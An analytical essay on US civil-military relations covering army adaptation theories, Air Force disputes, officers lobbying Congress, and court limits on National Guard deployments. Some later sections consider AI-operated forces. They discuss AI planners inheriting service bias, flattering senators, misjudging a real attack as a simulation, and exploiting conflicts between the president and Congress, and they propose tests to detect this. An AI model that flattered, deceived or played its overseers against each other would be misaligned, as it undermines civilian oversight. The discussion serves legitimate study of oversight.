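Despite their different labels, Avant and Long both think that the US Army formed its habits in the decades after the Civil War and passed them on through schools and promotions. They disagree about why the habits lasted. On Avant's account, a united government could have broken them by changing which officers got promoted, while on Long's account even that would have taken a very long time. Nobody tested this in Vietnam, because Kennedy changed the man at the top but left the promotion system mostly alone.

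A second rival explanation is the balance of power between states. The chief example, Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, compares Germany's blitzkrieg and Britain's air defenses before the Second World War with France's reliance on the fortified Maginot Line. As Long summarizes the argument, soldiers tend to resist change, and civilians force it on them when they see a serious foreign threat. The US Army of the 1960s faced a Soviet army in Europe that was far more dangerous to the United States than any guerrillas. An officer who kept preparing for war in Europe may have had sensible priorities, even if he was stubborn about Vietnam.

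The most damaging objection to the Vietnam case is that the Army may have been doing what its civilian leaders wanted. *The Myth of Military Myopia* (Caverley 2009) argues that voters prefer to fight with machines and firepower, even where these work badly, because the average voter then bears less of the cost. This gives an elected president good reason to fight that way. *Explaining U.S. Military Strategy*, Caverley's reply to critics, adds that the Johnson administration rejected officials' proposals to use more soldiers and less firepower. If so, the Army resisted Kennedy's wishes but carried out Johnson's. Caverley's argument would apply even more strongly to an AI-operated force, because voters could support a war without sending many of their neighbors to fight it.

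### How much the wars can prove

The theory has many competitors, and the evidence for it comes from only three wars, two countries and a couple of contrasting organizations. Malaya and Vietnam also differed in many ways that might affect how an army adapts. The guerrillas in Malaya never numbered more than about 8,000 and had no friendly state across the border to supply them. In Vietnam, the Americans faced hundreds of thousands of opponents and the regular army of North Vietnam. The British had also been policing colonies for generations. These differences alone might have led a reader to expect the British army to adapt more easily, without considering cabinets or Congress.

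American civilians were not especially divided at the time either, since Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress from 1961 to 1969. Avant can answer that the theory is about separately elected institutions, not parties, and the quarrel over McNamara's methods supports this. But the theory must then explain a large failure by a smaller disagreement among civilians.

The British record has exceptions too. In March 1914 about 60 cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than march against Protestants in Ulster who opposed self-government for Ireland. The cabinet was as unified, in Avant's sense, as any other, but the officers kept their posts and the war secretary resigned. Like the generals whom Lloyd George could not dismiss a few years later, they had powerful friends in Parliament or the press. A unified constitution does not prevent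 officers from having such friends. *Armed forces, states and threats*, a comparison of Britain and France, suggests that countries where soldiers and politicians have got along well build weaker institutions for controlling the military, and so control it less.

Desch objects that civilian control weakened after the Cold War, although the Constitution had not changed. His evidence is that American civilians got their way in 59 of 62 disputes with the military between 1938 and the end of the 1980s, but in only five of 12 in the 1990s. Avant disputes how weak civilian control was in the 1990s, noting that civilians sent troops to Haiti and Bosnia despite the military's reservations. Avant attributes the military's reluctance to civilians' failure to agree among themselves, which is close to Desch's explanation.

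The cases show only that officers responded to the prospect of reward, that a president failed to change an army whose promotions he did not control, and that the divided American system gave that army some protection from pressure to change. Three wars are too few to determine how much this protection mattered compared with the Army's culture or its worry about the Soviet Union.

### Three disputes over the US Air Force

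In *More Is Not Always Better* (2021), Marie Harnly, an Air Force officer, tests the theory on peacetime disputes, which involve no differences of terrain or enemy. She chose three cases in which the president and Congress disagreed about something the Air Force cared about. If division gives the military more freedom, the Air Force should have got more of what it wanted in each case.

Harnly looks separately at two stages, following the scholar Jeffrey Donnithorne. Before a decision the military advises, and it has autonomy if civilians adopt something close to its advice. After the decision it has to carry out the policy, and its room to maneuver depends on four attributes of the policy itself:

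- *Specificity* is how precisely the policy describes what the military must do.
- *Imminence* is how soon the military must do it.
- *Durability* is how long the policy is likely to last.
- *Enforceability* is how easily civilians can make the military comply.

A general told to "improve" pilot training at some point can do almost anything, but he has very little freedom if the law requires 20 hours of training a month for every pilot from January, makes funding depend on it, and repeats the requirement every year.

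| Dispute | What the Air Force wanted | Where the president and Congress stood | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring the A-10, from 2013 | To retire the whole fleet | Obama in favor, Congress against | Congress forbade it |
| Women in combat flying, 1991–93 | To let women fly in combat | Congress in favor, George H. W. Bush against | Congress lifted the legal ban, but the Pentagon kept women out until 1993 |
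| The Space Force, 2018–19 | To keep space operations in the Air Force | Trump in favor of a new service, most of Congress against at first | Congress created the service, with few instructions |

The A-10, an attack plane built to support ground troops, is the clearest case. In 2013 automatic budget cuts forced the Air Force to reduce spending, and its leaders estimated that retiring the fleet would save $4.2 billion through fiscal year 2019. President Obama backed them. Thirty-three members of Congress, most with Air Force bases in their states or districts, wrote to the Pentagon in protest, and Congress blocked the retirement in the next defense bill. The ban had all four attributes: it named the forbidden steps, such as putting the planes into storage; it took effect at once; Congress repeated it for eight years running; and Congress controlled the money. The president's support did not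 help the Air Force, because Congress could make this decision alone.

Harnly mainly criticizes Avant for assuming that the two branches share authority over the military, when in practice the Constitution often gives one branch the deciding power on a particular question. The military can play the branches off against each other only where both have a say.

The 1991 law allowed the services to assign women to combat aircraft but did not require it. Bush got a commission to study the question, the commission recommended keeping women out, and the Pentagon refused to assign them. The ban ended only after Clinton took office. Harnly concludes that the Air Force would have preferred a stricter law, since it agreed with Congress and a firm order would have settled the matter. This usefully corrects the assumption that soldiers always want more freedom. But it depends on treating the Air Force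 as a supporter of the change because its chief of staff, General Merrill McPeak, spoke for equal opportunity. McPeak also told senators that he would choose a man over a better-qualified woman for a combat mission.

By contrast, the Air Force lost the argument over creating the Space Force but gained freedom in how to build it. Trump first set up a joint command for space, which he could do without a new law, and then ordered the Pentagon to draft a plan for a separate service. Congress eventually agreed and created it in December 2019. The act was about seven pages long and contained little beyond limits on money and personnel, so Air Force leaders could build the new service largely as they liked.

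Harnly shows that division does not reliably free the military from civilian control, which refutes the strong version of the theory. The study is weaker evidence against Avant's own version, which says that military opinion counts for more when civilians disagree, other things being equal. To test that, Harnly would need similar disputes in which the president and Congress had agreed from the start. Harnly's cases were also famous ones that politicians followed closely, whereas Avant's officers in Vietnam got their way through training schedules and promotion lists, which seldom make the news.

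The subject matter may explain much of the difference. Congress has firm control over aircraft, personnel rules and the creation of services, and it could write an order about the A-10 that left no room for interpretation. A law that makes an army fight guerrillas well is much harder to write. An order such as "Be more patient in the villages" is neither specific nor enforceable, even if the civilians behind it are united. Under any constitution, orders about how to fight may leave soldiers more freedom than orders about what equipment to own.

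### Careers and habits in an AI-operated force

Avant's mechanism works through careers, so it could affect software only indirectly, through the people around it. Officers in a robotics command would write the requirements, choose the test scenarios and decide which systems were good enough to field. If they rose by impressing other officers, they would tend to pick systems that fought the way their service likes to fight. The systems might go on fighting that way long after those officers had retired.

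Suppliers have similar incentives, since a company's future depends on its next contract, which the Pentagon awards and Congress funds. A company with factories and data centers in enough states could keep an unwanted system in service, much as the A-10's bases kept that plane in service.

Professional bias could also get into the software even if no one's career were at stake. Developers might train a planning system on a service's manuals and records of past operations, then have the service's officers score the plans. If the US Army had built such a system in 1967, it would probably have learned to recommend artillery, while a Marine system might have recommended putting squads in villages. Neither system would have had interests of its own, but a president who asked for a different kind of war would have met the same resistance Kennedy did. The closest equivalent to a promotion board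 in such a force would be the test used to choose which version of a model replaces the last one, and whoever wrote that test would have the power that colonels and generals had over the majors in Avant's account.

Researchers could test for this bias by giving systems from two services the same thousand situations and the same civilian guidance, such as an instruction to accept slower progress in return for fewer civilian deaths. If the plans differed as the Army and the Marines differed in that Vietnamese province, the services' habits would have persisted even after AI replaced the soldiers. Retraining one system on the other's records would show whether the training records caused the difference.

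Testing the effect of divided civilian authority would require a separate experiment. The president's and Congress's guidance would agree in half of the situations and conflict in the other half. Avant's theory would gain support if conflict pushed the system's plans toward the service's own preference. It would lose support if the system reported the conflict and waited for an answer, or followed whichever instruction had legal priority. Researchers could repeat this experiment thousands of times, changing only whether the guidance conflicts, which they can't do with the war in Vietnam.

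It would still leave out the people, and the best evidence about them would come from conventional records. Promotion records could show whether the officers who were promoted had fielded the systems civilians asked for or had protected their service's favorite programs. Test records could show whether civilian officials or serving officers set the passing standard, and how quickly it changed when the president and Congress had agreed on a new policy and when they were still fighting over one.

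## What happens when officers turn to Congress against the president

The officers Avant describes frustrated Kennedy quietly, through training and promotions. Generals and admirals can also oppose a president more openly, by asking Congress for what he has refused them. Charles Stevenson, in *Warriors and Politicians* (2006), calls Congress an "escape valve" for officers who disagree with the executive branch. Stevenson worked on the staffs of four senators for more than twenty years, and he heard officers complain about the civilians above them and ask for help reversing those civilians' decisions.

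Scholars disagree about whether going around the president to Congress is a kind of disobedience. Feaver thinks it can amount to shirking, his word for doing what the military wants instead of what civilians want. Stevenson answers that the officer is working for the military's other civilian master. Both can be right, since a general who tells a senator that the army is too small may be informing Congress and looking after the army at once.

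### The lawful ways to reach Congress

Officers usually reach Congress by testifying. Committees call the heads of the services every year to explain the budget, and they can call other officers too. Before the Senate Armed Services Committee approves nominees for senior posts, it asks whether they will give their personal views on request, even if those views differ from the administration's, and nominees say yes. A general who later contradicts the president in answer to a question at a hearing is therefore keeping a promise, but the promise does not cover offering views that nobody requested.

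The Joint Chiefs of Staff, mainly the heads of the services and a chairman, can also speak up unasked. Federal law lets any of them make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department after informing the secretary of defense. Representative Carl Vinson got the original version of this provision into a 1949 law that otherwise gave the secretary more power. President Eisenhower later called the provision "legalized insubordination". Another law forbids superiors to retaliate against service members of any rank who contact a member of Congress.

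Stevenson describes an unwritten bargain in which the chiefs defend the president's budget in public even when they think it is too small. In return, they may tell Congress how much risk they see in it and how they would spend more money. Congress made part of this bargain official in 2016 by requiring the service chiefs to send it yearly lists of what the president's budget had left out.

### Grant between Johnson and Congress, 1867–68

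After the Civil War, President Andrew Johnson wanted to restore the southern states quickly, with little change in who ran them. The Republican majority in Congress wanted the army to stay in the South, register Black men to vote and supervise new state governments. General Ulysses Grant, who commanded the army, came to favor Congress's policy, partly because southerners were taking his soldiers to court for carrying out their duties.

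In March 1867 Congress overrode Johnson's veto and put ten southern states under five generals. It also added a section to an army funding bill to limit his control of the army. The section required the president to send all orders for military operations through Grant, and barred him from dismissing Grant or moving him out of Washington without the Senate's approval. Representative George Boutwell later wrote that Johnson's own secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, had secretly dictated the section to him. Johnson signed the bill under protest because the army needed the money.

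That summer the attorney general issued an opinion that narrowed the five generals' powers. Grant told his commanders that an opinion was not an order, and in July Congress passed a law that freed them from following the opinion. Johnson could still replace the generals, and he removed two of those who enforced Congress's policy most firmly. He also suspended Stanton and temporarily gave Grant the job. When the Senate rejected the suspension in January 1868, Grant gave the office back to Stanton, and Johnson accused Grant of breaking his word.

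In February Johnson dismissed Stanton outright, and Stanton shut himself in his office and refused to leave. Johnson then called in General William Emory, who commanded the troops around Washington, and asked about their recent movements. Emory brought up the rule that orders had to pass through Grant. Johnson objected that the rule conflicted with his powers as commander in chief, but Emory told him that officers would have to follow it. Two days later the House impeached Johnson, and in May the Senate acquitted him by one vote.

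The army kept enforcing Congress's laws in the South, so Congress got most of what it wanted. But to do this, Congress made the army's top general partly independent of the president, which is a much bigger step than listening to a general's complaints. For several days in February, nobody could be sure who was running the War Department. The law on Grant's command held because officers like Emory knew about it and were willing to tell the president so directly.

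### General Miles and the admirals

Officers have more often gone to Congress to protect their own positions. In 1902 Secretary of War Elihu Root wanted to create a general staff to plan for war, and to replace the army's commanding general with a chief of staff under the secretary. The commanding general, Nelson Miles, objected. According to Stevenson, he told a Senate committee made up entirely of Civil War veterans that the plan would "Germanize and Russianize" the army. The chairman announced that the bill had no chance that year.

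Miles also disclosed that American troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. President Theodore Roosevelt prepared papers to force him out, but backed down when several senators objected. Root then sent Miles on a long trip to Asia and Europe, organized letters to Congress, and gave friendly senators questions to ask retired generals who supported the bill. It passed in early 1903. Miles had used his friends in Congress to delay a sensible reform for a year, but their protection had also helped him expose crimes that the administration preferred to keep quiet.

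The admirals' revolt of 1949 was larger. President Truman was holding down military spending, and the Navy feared that the Air Force, which promised to win wars by atomic bombing, would take most of the money. In April, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled a 65,000-ton aircraft carrier five days after work on the hull began. The secretary of the navy resigned in protest. Senior naval officers stayed in their posts and passed material against the Air Force's new B-36 bomber to James Van Zandt, a Republican congressman and naval reservist, who called for an investigation.

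The investigation went badly for the admirals. A civilian Navy official had written an anonymous document that called the B-36 a "billion dollar blunder" and hinted at corruption. He retracted it when he testified in August, and the House Armed Services Committee unanimously found no evidence for the charges. In October the admirals made a better argument, that the country relied too heavily on atomic bombs. Admiral Arthur Radford said the threat of atomic attack would neither prevent a war nor win one. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Navy's top officer, supported his officers, and the administration removed him within weeks.

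On August 10, two months before Denfeld testified, Truman had signed the law giving the chiefs their right to make recommendations to Congress. Denfeld still lost his job. In March 1950 the committee called his removal a reprisal that would discourage other witnesses from giving "free and honest testimony", but it could not reinstate him. The carrier stayed cancelled, although Congress paid for a similar one after the Korean War began.

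Radford's testimony shows why such evidence is hard to use. He later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Eisenhower and defended a strategy based on threatening massive atomic retaliation. His view in 1949 may have had a lot to do with the Navy's lack of aircraft that could carry the bomb. Yet he had a point, because eight months later the United States was fighting a war in Korea that its atomic weapons had not prevented.

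### MacArthur's letter and the 1951 hearings

By early 1951 Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, and Truman wanted to keep the fighting inside Korea. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander there, wanted to blockade and bomb China and bring in Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. In December 1950 the administration had told commanders to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington.

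Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House, wrote to MacArthur in March and asked what he thought of using the troops from Taiwan. MacArthur replied that he agreed with Martin and that there was "no substitute for victory". He did not ask Martin to keep the letter private. Martin read it aloud in the House on April 5, and six days later Truman dismissed MacArthur.

MacArthur came home to parades and an invitation to address Congress. Two Senate committees then held joint hearings in closed session for nearly eight weeks and released a censored transcript each day. MacArthur testified that the Joint Chiefs shared his military views, but the chiefs then testified one after another and disagreed. General Omar Bradley, their chairman, said that MacArthur's strategy would involve the country in "the wrong war, at the wrong place". In passages that the censors removed, the chiefs also explained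 how few aircraft the United States would have left for a larger war.

The war stayed inside Korea, so Truman won on the policy, though Stevenson thinks dismissing MacArthur damaged Truman's presidency. The hearings helped Truman because senators could hear the chiefs as well as MacArthur. Senators had some reason to discount the chiefs' support, since less than two years earlier Truman had removed Denfeld for disagreeing. But officials had made much the same argument in private. In November 1950, for example, Defense Secretary George Marshall, a former general, had warned colleagues against war with China.

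### After the Goldwater-Nichols Act

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the president's principal military adviser. Until then the chiefs had given advice as a group, and they often weakened it to satisfy every service. The act preserved the chiefs' right to approach Congress.

A chairman who disagreed with a president could now be a formidable opponent. In 1993 President Clinton wanted to let gay men and lesbians serve openly. General Colin Powell, the chairman, opposed it along with the other chiefs, and Sam Nunn, the Democrat who led the Senate Armed Services Committee, held hearings that helped their side. Clinton retreated to the compromise known as "don't ask, don't tell", which gave the officers most of what they wanted. Stevenson believes Congress would otherwise have blocked the change. Congress repealed the restrictions in 2010, and the damage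 to discipline that the chiefs had predicted did not appear.

A better case for candid testimony came ten years later, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon was planning to occupy the country with about 50,000 troops. In February 2003 a senator pressed General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, for his own estimate. Shinseki said that keeping order after the fighting would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called that figure "wildly off the mark".

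Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already announced Shinseki's successor the year before, and Shinseki served out his term, though many people remember his estimate as the reason he lost his job. The estimate changed nothing, because Congress had authorized the war in October and did not reopen the question. Baghdad fell on April 9. Looters then stripped 17 of the 23 ministries that American officials had hoped to restore, and Stevenson judges there were probably too few troops to stop them even if someone had given the order.

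The chiefs' promise to give their personal views had worked as the Senate intended. One senator asked a useful question and got an honest answer, but Congress was unwilling to act on it.

### The 2025 video and the cut in senior officers

Members of Congress have also spoken directly to the troops. In November 2025, six Democratic lawmakers who had served in the military or in intelligence released a video telling service members that they may refuse unlawful orders. One was Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The others were Senator Elissa Slotkin and four members of the House. These five later filed their own *Brief for Amici Curiae* (2026) under the names of Goodlander, Crow and colleagues.

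President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth called the message sedition. Within a week, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Pentagon announced a review of Kelly's conduct and raised the possibility of recalling him to active duty for a court-martial. A recall was possible because officers who retire with a pension remain subject to military law. On January 5, 2026, Hegseth formally censured Kelly, and the Navy began proceedings that could lower his retired rank and pension.

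The censure covered more than the video. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists other remarks at issue, including Kelly's criticism of National Guard deployments in American cities, of the strikes on alleged drug boats, and of leaders who fired generals and kept "yes men" around them. Commenting on such things is a large part of an Armed Services Committee member's job.

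Kelly sued, and on February 12 Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon's punishment while the case continued. Leon wrote that representative government cannot work if legislators fear "reprisal by the Executive" (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Judge Rules Against Hegseth*). According to The Washington Times (2026), he thought Hegseth might have had an argument for punishing an active-duty officer, but no court had ever allowed it against a retired officer who was overseeing the military as a senator. Prosecutors also tried and failed to get a grand jury to indict Kelly, as The Pulse of NH's *Judge says Pentagon 'trampled on' Sen. Kelly's First Amendment rights* (2026) notes.

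The administration appealed. At the hearing in May, its lawyer argued that a retired officer who doesn't want the military's obligations "must give up the benefits", and that Kelly's later criticism suggested he had really been urging troops to disobey lawful orders. The judges seemed to favor Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

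The administration's worry has some basis, because the video did not say which orders were illegal, and a young soldier might have taken it as a senator's promise of support for any refusal. But punishing Kelly would discourage other retired officers from speaking out. They know the military well and no longer need the secretary's approval for their next post, so they are among the most useful critics Congress can hear from. Forty-one former military leaders backed Kelly in court, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*.

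Hegseth has also been cutting the number of serving senior officers. In May 2025 he ordered the services to cut at least a fifth of their active-duty four-star posts and a tenth of all generals and admirals. A 2026 plan would cut generals and admirals by 20 percent, or about 160 of roughly 800 posts. Hegseth argues that the military is top-heavy and that the country won the Second World War with far fewer four-star officers. Congress mostly sets upper limits on these numbers, so the secretary can leave many posts empty without its approval.

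Cutting the number of generals and admirals to 640 need not deprive Congress of information, because that is still far more than its committees could question in a year. The effect depends on how the Pentagon chooses who leaves. If officers think a frank answer at a hearing will count against them when the next list comes out, those who remain will be less useful as witnesses, however many there are.

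### Influence and information

Officers who went to Congress got their way mainly when a majority there already agreed with them, as in 1867 and 1993. Miles won only a delay, the admirals lost at first, and MacArthur lost altogether. This fits Harnly's finding, from the A-10 and other disputes, that officers do well when the branch with the power to decide supports them.

But counting open disputes may understate officers' influence, because a president who expects a general to complain to Congress may give in early. Stevenson cites research by Richard Betts, who found only one operation that a president launched over strong opposition from more than one of the Joint Chiefs. Congress had formally approved that operation, the 1983 peacekeeping mission to Lebanon, so the chiefs had nobody left to appeal to. Stevenson concludes that the military in practice has a veto over the use of force.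 This may be an overstatement, since presidents sometimes follow military advice because it is good.

The information Congress got from officers varied widely in quality. The corruption charges against the B-36 were false, and the chiefs' forecasts in 1993 were wrong. But Miles told the public about real atrocities, and Shinseki's estimate was much better than the Pentagon's. An officer's motives are a poor guide to whether he is right, since Miles was defending his own job and the chiefs in 1993 probably believed what they said. Congress did best when it could hear from officers on opposing sides, as it did with the Navy and the Air Force in 1949 and with MacArthur and the chiefs in 1951.

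Congress also has to ask questions. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal presented the budget in early 1949, newspapers had already reported that Truman had cut the chiefs' requests in half. Stevenson found that nobody in Congress asked Forrestal what the money Truman had cut would have bought.

### What an AI-operated force would lose

If AI operated the armed forces, much of the lobbying would disappear because only a few officers and companies would be left to do it. Congress would lose an even larger share of the information officers give it. If a single robotics command ran most operations, its commander would be the main witness on nearly everything, with no rival service to contradict him.

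If AI replaced troops, Congress would lose the most information from the lowest ranks. During the Iraq war, troops told their families that they lacked body armor, and Stevenson describes how congressional committees responded with sharp questions and extra money. Army officers complained about repeated deployments, and Congress made Rumsfeld accept 30,000 more soldiers. Congress didn't have to know what to ask, because people in the field noticed problems and had a reason to mention them. If a drone kept mistaking farm trucks for missile launchers, Congress would not hear about it from the drone. The only audience for the lawmakers' video in such a force would be the engineers and commanders who ran it.

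Shinseki had to answer from memory and experience, but a military AI system could keep every estimate and instruction on record, so a committee might question the system itself. If an AI planner had drafted the occupation of Iraq, for example, senators might have been able to put their question to an exact copy of it.

The copy might simply return 50,000. Shinseki's answer was valuable because he had his own view, based partly on commanding peacekeepers in Bosnia, and it differed from his superiors'. A planner trained to match the secretary's preferences would not produce a separate estimate. Congress would need a system that also recorded its best estimate without the secretary's limits, such as the number of troops it would send without a ceiling.

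Senators would also need to know that the Pentagon had not prepared a special version of the system for them. They could compare the copy's answers with those the working system had given commanders who asked the same questions. They could also test for flattery in a way they can't with a general, by having the copy answer the same question 500 times for a senator who favored the war and 500 times for one who opposed it. If the copy was honest, its estimates should not differ much between the two.

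The system's predictions would be a more reliable guide than its explanations of itself because they are easier to check. Anthropic's Mythos 5 reasoned itself into concluding that a real attack was a simulation, and a military model might give Congress an equally sincere and mistaken account of its decisions. If a planner had correctly forecast the looting in one city, Congress would have some reason to trust it about the next.

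None of this would make the system report to Congress unasked, as the Joint Chiefs may. Congress could require an automatic report whenever, say, a commander overruled the system's estimate of civilian deaths. Letting the system decide what Congress ought to hear would be riskier, because it could then play the president and Congress off against each other as officers do, and far more often. A fixed list of reportable events would give Congress some of the information without the lobbying, but it would miss any problem its drafters had not foreseen.

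Congress could have an official swear that the copy of the AI before the committee was the one in use and that nobody had altered its records, so that a person would be answerable for false testimony. But if that official served under the secretary of defense, the secretary could remove him for an unwelcome answer, as the administration removed Denfeld.

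## Can courts restrain a force that has no soldiers to hold liable?

A secretary of defense can remove an official who gives Congress an unwelcome answer, but removing an official does not end a court order, because the order binds whoever takes over the job. Judges can also fine or jail people who disobey. These orders and penalties apply to people, so courts would have far fewer people to command or punish if AI operated the force.

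### How a ruling reaches a unit

Suppose a governor wants federal troops to stop patrolling a city. Whoever sues needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the patrols caused and that a court could remedy. Believing that the patrols are illegal is not enough. The judge must also be willing to decide the case. Under the political question doctrine, courts turn away disputes that they think the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president, and they have often treated disputes over wars this way.

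If the governor wins, the judge issues an injunction, usually against the secretary of defense rather than the president. Pentagon lawyers pass it to the headquarters in charge, which tells the unit's commander to withdraw the troops. Under the federal rules, an injunction also binds subordinates who know about it and outside companies that knowingly help them break it.

If the patrols continue, the judge can hold the people responsible in contempt. Civil contempt pressures people to comply, for example by fining them daily or jailing them until they obey. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. Injured people may also sue for damages, and prosecutors may charge anyone who committed a crime.

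### The captain, the general and the steel mills

The classic case on damages, *Little v. Barreme* (1804), arose from an undeclared naval war with France. In 1799 Congress let the Navy stop American ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's orders also covered ships coming from French ports, as Maniscalco (2018) recounts in *The Constitutional Objector*. Captain George Little followed the orders and seized a Danish ship that had just left a French port. The Supreme Court held that the president's instructions could not make the seizure legal and that Little was personally liable for it. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse Little because he was only obeying orders.

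Little owed about $8,500, and Congress paid it for him in 1807. The rule still gave captains good reason to read the statute for themselves before acting on an order.

A similar suit today would probably fail. When someone sues a federal employee over an ordinary wrong committed on the job, a 1988 law makes the government the defendant instead, and the government has not agreed to be sued over wartime combat or injuries in foreign countries. The Supreme Court has also nearly stopped letting people sue federal officers personally for violating the Constitution, as in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) and *Goldey v. Fields* (2025). Replacing soldiers with AI would therefore remove defendants whom the law already protects from most claims.

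In *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), the army disobeyed a judge's order. Early in the Civil War, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of burning railroad bridges, and held him in Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered General George Cadwalader to bring Merryman to court and justify holding him. Cadwalader sent an aide with a letter instead, explaining that President Lincoln had authorized him to suspend the right to such a hearing. Taney then sent a marshal to seize Cadwalader for contempt, but the guards at the fort would not let the marshal in.

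Taney wrote that he had done all he could and sent his opinion to Lincoln, who continued to suspend habeas corpus. The army handed Merryman over to civilian authorities that summer, and he never stood trial. In 1863 Congress gave officers a defense against lawsuits over arrests made on the president's orders.

The human guards at Fort McHenry sided with their commander against the chief justice of the United States, so robot guards could hardly have been worse for the court. Even the marshals who carry out judges' orders work for the Justice Department, and so for the president.

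President Truman obeyed the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, he told his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued Sawyer, and the Court ruled 6 to 3 that no statute allowed the seizure and neither did the president's powers as commander in chief. Truman disagreed strongly, but he gave the mills back the same day, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed.

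In *Youngstown*, the mills had kept running under their own managers, and the seizure ended because the president accepted that he had lost. No soldier's conscience or fear of a lawsuit played a part. *Youngstown* and *Merryman* both suggest that compliance depends mostly on the people at the top. That is a problem for anyone who relies on soldiers to enforce court orders, but it also means that replacing soldiers with AI might weaken the courts less than it first seems.

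### Captain Smith's lawsuit

In 2016, Captain Nathan Smith, an Army intelligence officer, challenged the war on the Islamic State in *Smith v. Obama*. He did not object to fighting the war, but argued that without approval from Congress, his orders left him to choose between punishment for disobeying and breaking his oath to the Constitution. Maniscalco reports that the case failed on standing because the judge did not accept this as a sufficient injury. The judge also held that whether authorizations from 2001 and 2002 covered the new war was a political question.

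On appeal, the government argued that courts cannot review the legality of a war even if Congress never authorized it. In 2018 the appeals court dismissed the case as moot because Smith had left active duty, so it did not have to decide that question.

Service members got further in court during the Vietnam War. In *Orlando v. Laird* (1971), an appeals court agreed to consider whether Congress had authorized the war that two soldiers had been ordered to join, then found that Congress had done so by paying for the war and extending the draft. The government made a similar argument against Smith, pointing to the billions of dollars Congress had provided. Even a soldier who gets a hearing may therefore lose if Congress has kept funding the war.

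### The National Guard cases of 2025 and 2026

The National Guard cases are the best recent evidence on whether the military obeys courts. Governors normally command their states' Guard units, but a president can take command of them by federalizing them. President Trump relied on section 12406 of Title 10, which allows this in an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

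Trump first used it in Los Angeles in June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, over the objection of Governor Gavin Newsom. On June 12 Judge Charles Breyer ordered him to return control of the Guard to Newsom, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the order the same day (JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control*). A week later the Ninth Circuit let the troops stay, ruling that Trump had probably acted lawfully, but it rejected the idea that courts could not review his decision at all (JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployed in California*, 2025).

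The government came closest to open defiance in Portland, Oregon. On Saturday, October 4, Judge Karin Immergut blocked the use of Oregon's Guard there. That night about 100 members of California's Guard arrived in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Sends California Guard to Oregon After Court Setback* (2025). Her order had not mentioned California's troops, so on Sunday she issued a wider one. She considered the use of California's troops "in direct contravention" of the first order, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge again blocks Trump from sending National Guard troops to Portland* reported.

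Members of Oregon's own Guard were also at an immigration building in Portland that Saturday night, between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., starting about six hours after the judge's order, according to The Spokesman-Review. The deployment became public only when a trial opened on October 29 (OPB's *National Guard troops briefly deployed to Portland despite judge's order*, 2025). The government's lawyer did not say how many troops went or who had sent them, and Immergut put off deciding whether the deployment was contempt. It may have been defiance, or the order may have been slow to travel down the chain of command.

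The Chicago order held better. *Motion Seeking Summary Affirmance and Vacatur of Partial Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), filed by the state and city, gives the dates. Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard on October 4, and troops from Texas followed. On October 9 a judge barred both the federalization and the deployment. An appeals court let the troops remain under federal command but kept them off the streets, and most of them spent the next weeks waiting.

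On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to lift the bar in *Trump v. Illinois*. Five justices reasoned that "regular forces" probably means the professional military, not civilian police. On that reading, the president can federalize the Guard only if he is unable to enforce the law even with the Army, and probably only where the Army could legally enforce it in the first place. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the Army from enforcing the law. The Court expressly left open whether judges can review a president's finding that the conditions for federalizing the Guard exist. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds, and three justices dissented.

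Eight days later Trump announced that the Guard would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* notes that he added that the government might come back "in a much different and stronger form". By January 9 no federalized troops remained in Illinois, though about 195 were still at a base in North Carolina, waiting to go home. Around the same time, the Ninth Circuit lifted its holds on the orders in the California and Oregon cases.

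*Newsom v. Trump* continued even though no troops remained deployed. On October 23, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld the original injunction and found that the deployment had violated the separation of powers (Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). The Justice Department had tried to drop its appeal, but the court refused, according to Moore (2026), in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. Law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, expects the ruling to have little immediate effect. He thinks it matters for the next emergency because it confirms that courts can review such deployments with only limited deference to the president.

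The president commands the Washington, D.C., National Guard without having to federalize it. A judge ruled against Guard patrols in the city in November 2025, but an appeals court let them continue. The patrols had lasted more than 14 months when judges heard arguments on October 14, 2026 (Associated Press' *Appeals court will hear arguments on Trump's National Guard deployment*, 2026).

The government mostly obeyed court orders that were in force, with Portland the main exception. Delay was a bigger problem than disobedience. The troops in Los Angeles stayed under federal command for more than six months, and the appeals court did not rule that this was probably illegal until ten months after Trump had announced their withdrawal.

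### What presidential immunity changes

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts and none for private ones. The Court did not settle how much of the commander in chief's role counts as core. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered a Navy commando team to assassinate a rival would be immune.

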